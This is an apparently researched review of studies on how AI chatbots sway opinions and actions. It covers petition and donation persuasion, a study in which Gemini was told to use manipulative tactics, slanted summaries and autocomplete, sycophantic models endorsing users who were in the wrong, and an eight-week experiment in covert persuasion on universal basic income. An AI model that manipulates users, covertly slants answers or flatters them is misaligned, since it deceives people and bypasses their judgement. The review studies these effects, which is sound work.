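Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could get people to act, which takes more effort than changing an opinion on a 100-point scale. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a chatbot tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group talked with a chatbot about something neutral. Signing meant going to another website, entering a name and email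 address, and agreeing to receive the organisation's emails.

The persuasive chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects are at least comparable to those of many earlier experiments with other methods, including face-to-face canvassing. The researchers counted completed signatures rather than relying on people to report their own behaviour. But people had little to lose by signing, and they were already taking part in a paid study and had time to do it.

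Supplying facts, which had worked well on opinions, did not help chatbots get people to act. In the first experiment, chatbots that supplied facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But they were no better at getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 12 percentage points compared with 13. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight approaches.

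| Approach | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A combination of all the approaches | 23.7 |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Starting with a small commitment and building up | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

One explanation is that the chatbots affected opinions and signing in different people. The effects on opinion were mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the effects on signing were mostly among those who did. Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament has little to learn from more facts about it, but may never have signed anything to support it.

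Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that effects on opinion and on action are uncorrelated, but their data can't establish this. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight approaches in the second. With so few data points, both results are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. All eight approaches also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The poor performance of facts is better evidence, because it appeared in both experiments. It means a chatbot's effect on opinion is an uncertain guide to its effect on what people do.

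The contest with professional persuaders included a test of fundraising. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to win donations for the charity from a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the chatbot by 21 pence. The chatbot relied on facts about what a donation would achieve rather than facts about the problem in general. When the researchers gave people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the chatbot had a detectable effect.

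### Whether manipulative tactics work better

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly asked chatbots to argue well. In a study of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also told a chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro, to use tactics that weaken people's reasoning. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

Each person considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Those considering an investment divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one. The chatbot had a hidden goal, such as steering them to the risky fund. One group's chatbot had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, while another's had instructions not to deceive or invent information. The control group read one-sided information cards. Afterwards participants could act on their choice,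 for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, but the participants didn't know that.

The researchers used another LLM to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and social pressure. It found at least one in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies when the researchers told the chatbot to use them, and in 8.8% when they told it only to persuade.

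The manipulative version of the chatbot used such tactics more than three times as often as the other version, but it was not reliably more effective. On public policy, both versions changed more minds and won more petition signatures than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. In the investment task, both versions were again better than the cards at changing people's minds and getting them to stake their bonus. The manipulative version was better than the other at strengthening views people already leaned toward. In the health task, the manipulative version changed more people's minds than the other version or the cards did. The version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences about supplements.

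The results for individual tactics were also mixed. People were less likely to move toward the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on people's surroundings, such as the information available to them. These are only correlations. A chatbot might appeal to fear because the person is already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the instructions at random.

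A developer who counts manipulative phrases in a chatbot's output therefore learns how often it tries to manipulate people, but not how often it succeeds. Results from one country also may not apply in another. People in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to act on their choices about policy and health, even though the conversations and cards strengthened their beliefs less.

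## How ordinary answers shift opinions when no one asked for persuasion

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics want information, and nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them. Its answers can still shift their opinions, though usually less than answers from a chatbot that argues for a side.

### Accurate summaries that lean

The experiment by Shu and colleagues comes closest to isolating this effect. GPT-4o's summaries of the Seattle strike and the 1968 student protests were accurate, and the researchers had not asked for a political angle. People who read them still ended up 0.1 points more liberal, on a five-point scale, than people who read Wikipedia's.

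An accurate summary can favor one side because it has to leave out most of what happened. One account of the Seattle strike could explain the workers' grievances at length and mention the disruption to the city in half a sentence, and another could do the reverse, without either containing a factual error. Readers may not notice what is missing. When Park and colleagues planted errors in moral arguments, people found omissions the hardest to spot. Word choice can also favor one side, as when a summary says students "campaigned for" a new department or "pressured" a university into creating one.

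Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to write liberal-leaning summaries of events similar to the strike and the student protests, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even when it wasn't told to write as a historian and teacher. But they measured readers' opinions on only two events, so we can only infer that the other summaries would shift opinions too.

Among the deliberately slanted summaries, the liberal versions moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by about 0.2 points each, while the conservative versions had a significant effect only on conservative readers (0.17 points). Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write from a conservative viewpoint may have conflicted with GPT-4o's own lean and made those summaries less effective.

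### Ordinary conversations about policy

A conversation gives a chatbot more chances to influence someone than a summary does. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured the effect of such conversations and compared it with the effect of deliberative polls, a method political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then take the survey again. The change in their answers suggests what the public would think if it had time to consider the issues.

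Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls of this kind from 2019 to 2023. Some concerned taxes, voting or energy, but more than half were about how AI chatbots should behave. Each of the 4,088 Americans in a new sample rated proposals on one topic on a scale of 0 to 10, talked with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. In the policy discussions, the models' only hidden instruction was not to reveal their name or maker, so their replies were close to default answers.

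The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had one said it changed their views. Their ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on political proposals and 1.30 on proposals about chatbots. Part of this movement is noise, because people seldom give the same rating twice. But their views shifted significantly compared with those of the people who talked about travel. The effect was modest compared with that of chatbots told to persuade.

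Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the policy conversations. This was true of both the political proposals and those about chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues found no such pattern among the people who talked about travel, so neither chatting nor answering twice explains it.

The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but widened by 0.03 points after the chatbot conversations, a change indistinguishable from zero. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group.

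Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could be responsible, because a chatbot may tell users what they want to hear more often than people with opposing views would. They did not test this. Participants in deliberative polls also have to answer objections from people who disagree with them, whereas chatbot users can steer the conversation away from anything unwelcome.

The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although users liked some much more than others. People rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 significantly lower ratings on most of these qualities. How much people enjoy a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them.

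Ordinary answers may shift opinions less on subjects where people have already taken sides. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised political issues. By contrast, people may have thought little about many of the proposals in *DeliberationBench*, such as ranked-choice voting or the sources a chatbot should cite.

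### Chatbots with a hidden lean

Other researchers deliberately slant a chatbot and hide this from participants. Their experiments test how a lean as strong as the one they built in could affect users who don't know about it. They don't measure the effect of default answers.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants used it to learn about two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most treated it like a search engine, and about 81% of opening questions took the form "What is covenant marriage?"

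The conservative chatbot moved Democrats toward the conservative position on topics that conservatives usually support. Their odds of a larger shift in that direction were about 2.7 times those of Democrats who used the neutral version. The liberal chatbot moved Republicans away from the conservative position on the same topics. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties, but the liberal one had no more effect than the neutral one.

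This last result occurred because the neutral chatbot had already moved both parties in a liberal direction. This may be another case of influence without intent. But every participant used a chatbot, so the shift could also have come from learning what an unfamiliar policy was, and an encyclopedia might have had the same effect.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They submitted a first budget to the chatbot, discussed it, and then made a final decision. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot leaned against their party.

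| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All of these changes except the last were too large to be due to chance. The changes may be larger than a chatbot would produce in ordinary use, because the task required people to ask for feedback and the money was imaginary. Almost half of the participants also asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, which few did when learning about the obscure topics.

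Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the rhetorical techniques in the budget conversations. The three chatbots did not differ significantly in how often they used techniques such as appeals to authority, but they emphasised different aspects of the problem. The conservative one wrote about "the safety of our citizens", and the liberal one about investing in education and welfare for a fairer society. The political lean came from the selection of content, as it did in the summaries of the strike.

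Just over half of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and it appeared to influence them as much as it influenced the others. But the groups were small, and people judged the bias only after the conversations, so recognising it could still have offered modest protection that went undetected.

### Suggestions that finish the user's sentences

Writing tools that suggest how to continue a sentence can also expose people to a model's slant. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which hidden instructions had made either favourable or hostile to social media.

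In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the hostile one moved it by 0.19 in the other direction. Few people noticed the slant. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed with it.

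Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the slant strong. Raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. An ordinary writing assistant would rarely be that consistent, so its effect would probably be smaller.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments by several of the same researchers, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and some received AI suggestions that favoured it. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the opinions of those who received them ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. This is several times the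 shift that GPT-4o's summaries produced, though the scales measured different opinions.

The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers recorded opinions weeks before the writing task, so people were less likely to remember their earlier answers and stick to them. Those who used the slanted assistant moved toward its position, while those who wrote unaided did not. Most users again thought the assistant was balanced, and warning them about its slant made no difference.

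### Why writing a view may change it

The arguments in the suggestions don't seem to account for the whole shift in opinion on their own. In the first experiment, the researchers gave some people a list of the assistant's arguments to read before they wrote, and the list had less effect than the suggestions. However, people may have read the list less attentively than text that appeared in the middle of their own sentence.

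Dolan quotes Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the experiments, on three ways writing could add to the effect. Suppose a woman with mixed feelings about standardised tests accepts a suggestion that they give poor students a fair chance.

She may feel uncomfortable that what she wrote conflicts with what she thinks, and change her opinion to remove the conflict. Psychologists call this discomfort cognitive dissonance. Or she may not have had a settled opinion, and may infer one from what she wrote, as self-perception theory predicts. A third possibility is biased scanning, in which writing brings to mind arguments in favour of testing and crowds out those against, so that she thinks of the favourable ones first when she answers the survey.

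The experiments could not determine which explanation was right. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too. Dissonance and self-perception could explain this only if the suggestions had influenced what these people wrote in their own words. Biased scanning fits better, because reading an argument brings it to mind even if the reader rejects it. But people chose for themselves whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the rest in other ways.

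Jakesch and colleagues argue that their results are also evidence against ordinary persuasion as the explanation. The assistant affected what people wrote from the first sentence, whereas a series of convincing arguments should change minds gradually. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since one good argument in the first suggestion could have the same effect.

If writing does change opinions, chatbots may influence people through the text they draft for them as well as through their answers. People who ask for a letter to a politician and send it with few changes have put their names to its arguments. But the effect might be weaker than with autocomplete, because they have not composed the letter sentence by sentence.

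### When a chatbot takes the user's side

A sycophantic chatbot leans toward whatever the user already thinks rather than toward a fixed position, so the usual worry is that it will make people more certain and more extreme. The findings of two large studies published in 2026 seem to conflict on whether it does.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every selected post, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

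The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on scales from 1 to 7, when the reply took their side.

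| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the warmth of the reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed to come from AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect on belief did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or on whether people thought a human had written it. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. Participants trusted the endorsing chatbot more than the critical one and were more willing to use it again.

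Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 Americans each complete ten of 30 tasks of the kind economists use in experiments, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing in a fund, estimating a tax bill or deciding how much to pay for coffee. Participants first said which way they were leaning on each task, for instance toward giving little or giving a lot. They then decided either without a chatbot, after chatting with an ordinary one for about three minutes, or after chatting for the same time with one told to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

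The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and the share rose to 77% with the more sycophantic version. The ordinary chatbot was also 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when the user leaned toward the side it supported.

People who lean toward giving a lot and people who lean toward giving little made more similar decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The average difference between the two sides was 1.03 SD without a chatbot and about 0.81 SD after talking to it. Both sides moved toward each other by roughly equal amounts. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on the gap, which should have widened if sycophancy makes people more extreme.

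Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected the chatbot to push the two sides apart instead, though an earlier question about sycophancy may have encouraged that answer.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and in such tasks more random decisions can look like convergence. When the researchers instead used people's certainty about which option was best in those three tasks, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.13 SD. Randomness does not explain the rest, because people's answers also became 0.12 SD more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

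The result is probably not limited to the two models in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment.

### How biased advice can bring people together

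Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learn something from the chatbot and allow for its flattery. In simplified form:

what the user infers = the advice − the slant the user expects

In an invented example, two investors are deciding how much of $100 to put into a risky fund. Without advice, the bold one would choose $70 and the cautious one $30. The chatbot's information points to $50, but it shifts its advice $10 toward the user's preference, so it recommends $60 to the bold investor and $40 to the cautious one. If both expect this, they correct for it and infer $50. If each then moves halfway to that figure, they choose $60 and $40, and the gap between them falls from $40 to $20.

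| Chatbot's slant | Slant the users expect | Bold investor's choice | Cautious investor's choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | $70.00 | $30.00 | $40 |
| $10 | $10 | $60.00 | $40.00 | $20 |
| $10 | None | $65.00 | $35.00 | $30 |
| $25 | $10 | $67.50 | $32.50 | $35 |
| $25 | None | $72.50 | $27.50 | $45 |

Even users who take the advice at face value move closer together when the slant is mild, because $60 is less than the bold investor wanted. They move apart only in the last case, where the chatbot recommends more than the bold investor wanted and less than the cautious one did. A chatbot can therefore agree with people most of the time and still moderate their decisions, as long as its advice is less extreme than their first inclination.

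Some of the evidence fits this account. The two sides converged more in conversations where the chatbot gave more facts or raised a larger share of opposing considerations. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than less frequent users, which would fit if experience teaches users to discount flattery. But frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have paid more attention to the advice.

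### Why the two studies differ

Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that criticised the user, without including a group that used no chatbot. The difference between the two groups therefore doesn't show whether the sycophantic chatbot changed people's opinions compared with not asking. Suppose people would rate their belief that they were in the right at 4.5 without any advice. The groups would differ by one point if endorsement raised the rating to 5.5 and criticism left it unchanged, but also if endorsement did nothing and criticism lowered it to 3.5. The researchers tried neutral replies, but found that people often took them as endorsements.

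Both studies suggest that people hold more firmly to their position when a chatbot agrees with them more. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot left the two sides about 0.18 SD further apart than the ordinary one did. In their tasks, though, the ordinary chatbot, which was also sycophantic, still moderated people's decisions compared with using none.

The subject probably matters too. A chatbot may have information about taxes and investments that the user lacks, but it has only one side's account of a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which might have changed the user's mind. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and the rest, but their moral tasks were about giving small sums to a stranger, which involves no grievance and little pride. They acknowledge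 that sycophancy may entrench people more on matters closer to their identity.

Even the findings about what users like are compatible. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred agreement to criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. People may enjoy the usual amount of agreement without wanting more. An experiment on real quarrels that included people who used no chatbot would show whether ordinary sycophancy makes people more stubborn or just fails to make them less stubborn.

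### When influence is learning

A change of opinion is not in itself a harm, since someone may turn against a tax because they have learned who pays it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's influence could be harmful if it favours one political side, has no connection to the truth, or bypasses people's own judgement. They propose deliberative polls as a standard because people who disagree about a policy can still agree that hearing balanced evidence and opposing views is a fair way to decide.

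By this standard, the six models did fairly well, but matching the polls does not prove that the influence was good. People may have reached similar conclusions for worse reasons. The poll organisers also chose the briefing materials, so a chatbot could match a bias in them. And a correlation stays the same if every value rises by the same amount, so a chatbot that made people slightly more favourable to every proposal would score just as well. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that a chatbot might do better than a deliberative poll, by supplying facts the participants never heard, and would then seem to fail. They advise against training models to match the polls.

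Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, which is good evidence that they learned something. Most of the 30 tasks had no correct answer, however, so it is harder to judge whether convergence on those tasks was an improvement. If a generous person becomes less generous and a stingy person becomes more generous, their choices are more alike but not necessarily better. Participants were more confident that they had chosen well, but Shaw and Nave's participants also became more confident when half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

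The slanted writing assistants are harder to defend. They shifted people's opinions more than a list of the same arguments did. The extra shift seems to have come from the way the suggestions entered people's writing, rather than from people weighing the arguments, and most did not know their opinions had shifted. This is closer to bypassing a person's judgement than informing it, whether or not a designer intended the slant.

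When a chatbot gives advice about a quarrel, it may harm someone who took no part in the conversation, such as the person who never receives an apology. But feeling more in the right is a mistake only for people who were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues could assume that participants were in the wrong in the imagined disputes, which forum users had already judged, but not in the real ones, where some participants may have had good reason to stand firm.

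GPT-4o's summaries of the Seattle strike are a borderline case. A reader who knew nothing about the strike and came to see strikes as more reasonable may have learned why workers resort to them, but may also have missed facts that would have made strikes seem less reasonable. Researchers could test this by showing readers what the summary omitted and asking for their opinions again. If readers' opinions moved back, the selection of facts would have caused the shift, and readers would have had reason to object to it.

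A slight lean would hardly matter in one history teacher, but it matters more in a model that answers millions of people, because a single model's errors don't offset one another the way many teachers' errors partly do. Using several chatbots may not solve this, since the six that Hewitt and colleagues tested moved opinions in much the same way.

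## How much chatbot influence reaches an electorate

A chatbot's answer can change a vote only if the voter sees it and accepts it. In the experiments where chatbots were told to persuade people, researchers paid every participant to have the conversation, so the results show how much such conversations sway people but not how often they happen outside the experiments.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

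In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla let people choose what to talk about with a chatbot. They built their own platform, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Those who joined spent at least four weeks getting used to the platform. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026.

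One group of 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, used the same chatbot without those instructions. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

The chatbot had hidden instructions to bring up UBI only when a conversation already touched on a related subject, such as jobs, taxes or automation. It was to add one or two sentences for or against the policy, at most once per conversation. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday questions offer an opening to mention it.

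Even so, the chatbot had few chances to mention UBI. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the first group to come across it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics to the home page for users in all three groups. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned UBI at least once to 60% of the first group, but in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

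After eight weeks, the hidden persuasion had moved people's views of universal basic income by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction compared with the other two groups, an effect only just distinguishable from zero. The group of 632 then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn. That conversation moved the group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

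Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. They counted supporters as yes votes and everyone else as no votes. The open conversation shifted this imaginary vote by 21 percentage points, while the hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which could have been chance.

Some users noticed the hidden persuasion. Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot throughout, those given the slanted one rated it 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on seeming biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that covertly slants its chatbot may therefore lose customers, though people trusted the slanted version about as much as the ordinary one and sent it about as many messages. Participants had agreed beforehand that they might see persuasive material, so they may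 have been more alert than ordinary users.

### Why the hidden persuasion did so little

The 0.034 figure is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people to whom the chatbot never made its case. To estimate the effect on those it reached, the researchers divided by the increase in exposure. Among people who took the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points:

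effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

Velez and colleagues report 0.068, presumably because they used unrounded figures. The increase is smaller than the 60% exposure rate mainly because the chatbot sometimes mentioned UBI without clearly arguing its side. The calculation assumes that the instructions had no effect on people to whom the chatbot never clearly argued its side.

If low exposure had been the only problem, the people the chatbot reached would have moved by about 0.36 SD, as they did after the open conversation, and the average across the whole group would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 SD. Low exposure therefore explains the halving of the effect. The remaining fivefold reduction, from 0.18 to 0.034 SD, must have come from a weaker or less lasting effect on the people exposed.

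A passing remark gives people less to think about than an argument does. In a typical conversation where the hidden persuader raised universal basic income (UBI), the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, versus 212 in the open conversation. The models could persuade people, since in a separate test of open conversations about UBI they shifted opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

The effect may also have worn off between remarks. The hidden instructions had an effect of 0.099 SD among people who, within a day of the final survey, had a conversation that offered an opening for UBI. But people's own use of the chatbot determined who was in this subgroup, so the figure is less reliable than the main result. More exposure did not seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as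 those with the fewest, but the hidden instructions had no larger effect on them.

### What the experiment leaves open

Some features of the experiment probably made hidden persuasion easier than it would be in practice. UBI has had some support in both parties, and people would presumably be harder to persuade on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. The payments and suggested topics also created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would.

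Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The researchers kept the models' instructions restrained to avoid suspicion, and they did not train the models to be more persuasive or give them slanted sources. Participants had also used the chatbot for only a few weeks before the persuasion began, whereas many people have used ChatGPT for years. A determined company might achieve more, although arguing harder would make the attempt easier to notice.

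The experiment cannot show how much default answers influence voters. All three groups used the same two models, so comparing the groups cannot reveal the effect of any lean the models picked up in training. The hidden instructions also made the models insert a remark about one policy into conversations about something else, whereas a default slant appears when people ask about a political subject themselves, and it can run through the whole answer and affect many issues at once.

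An earlier test on the same platform came closer to that situation. Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to stress its benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. Those who got the favourable version were 0.17 SD more positive about social media afterwards than those who got the balanced one, and the difference was still 0.10 SD three weeks later. The slant was deliberate and stronger than it would be in most default answers, so this test does not measure the effect of default answers either. But it suggests that a hidden slant has more influence when the conversation is about the slanted subject.

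### How often people ask about politics

How much chatbots influence an electorate depends on how often people raise political subjects with them. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 conversations that Americans had with Claude during one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations.

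Interest in politics rose sharply as the vote approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood on an issue. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures.

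These figures depend on how Anthropic defines politics. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses other company data, from April and May 2026, and sorts conversations by their main subject. By that measure, politics made up about half a percent of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. About 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share rose from about 0.4% to 0.5%, while it barely changed in 22 states with later primaries. The elections themselves, rather than a national rise in interest, therefore seem to prompt people to ask about politics.

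Political use has grown since the previous election, though the figures are not fully comparable. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of all use of Anthropic's products in 2024, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the vote. The 2024 figures include use by businesses that build Claude into their own software, while the 2026 figures cover only Anthropic's consumer app.

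Surveys count people rather than conversations, and they give higher figures. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots to get information about the election, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. A news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), adds that the share was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older people. Of those who used chatbots for election information, 76% looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had seen elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

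*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a poll of 1,892 registered voters by the firm Change Research in May. In the poll, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, a larger share than Pew later found doing so. The share was 21% among voters under 35 and 9% among those undecided about which party to support for Congress. The people whose votes are easiest to win may therefore be among the least likely to ask a chatbot.

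A count of chatbot users may understate how many people are exposed to AI-written information about candidates. In the same poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search, which often shows an AI-written summary above the results, so many people could read a model's account of a candidate without opening a chatbot. The count could also overstate influence, because people don't necessarily believe what they read. When the pollsters asked whether AI tools or the candidates themselves gave more accurate information about candidates, 14% chose AI, 36% chose the candidates and another 36% said neither was accurate.

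### Why shares of conversations and shares of voters differ

About 3% of adults told Pew that they had sought a chatbot's suggestions on how to choose a candidate, yet users asked whom or what to vote for in only one of every 10,000 Claude conversations. Both figures could be right, because people have many conversations about other things. If 100 people each have 100 conversations with a chatbot in the months before an election, and ten of them ask about the election once each, then 10% of the users have asked about it, but only ten of the 10,000 conversations, or 0.1%, are about the election.

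The share of conversations can also overstate the number of voters involved, since one enthusiast might start a new conversation about every race on the ballot. It leaves out everyone who doesn't use Claude, and Claude's users may differ from those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Anthropic's September analysis also covered one week, whereas a survey respondent might be recalling a question asked a month earlier.

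Survey respondents may misremember what they asked, or count a question about how to register as seeking election information. Anthropic explains that its tool for such research has Claude read a sample of conversations and answer fixed questions about each one. The shares therefore depend on Claude's judgment of what each conversation is about. The surveys are the better source for estimating how many voters chatbots reach, while the conversation data are more useful for finding out what people ask.

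Chatbot advice can affect a vote even if people rarely ask for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who was torn over the primary for mayor of Los Angeles and wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the city council member Nithya Raman. Taylor had asked for strategic advice and for links to progressive groups, so the answer reflected the request more than any political leaning in the model.

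### From changed votes to an election result

The effect on a result depends on how many people change their votes and on how evenly the changes divide between the candidates:

net shift = share who ask × share of those who switch × (share of switches one way − share the other way)

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of voters ask a chatbot about a two-candidate race, 3% of those switch candidates as a result, and 70% of the switches go to the same candidate. The net shift is 0.10 × 0.03 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points.

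In a state with 5 million voters, 500,000 people would ask a chatbot and 15,000 would switch, with 10,500 going to one candidate and 4,500 to the other. The favoured candidate would gain a net 6,000 votes and the opponent would lose as many, so the gap would change by 12,000. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million, though most elections are not that close.

The table shows how much the answer depends on each assumption.

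| Voters who ask | Askers who switch | Switches in the same direction | Net shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 70% | 0.12 |
| 10% | 3% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 3% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 1% | 70% | 0.04 |
| 30% | 3% | 70% | 0.36 |

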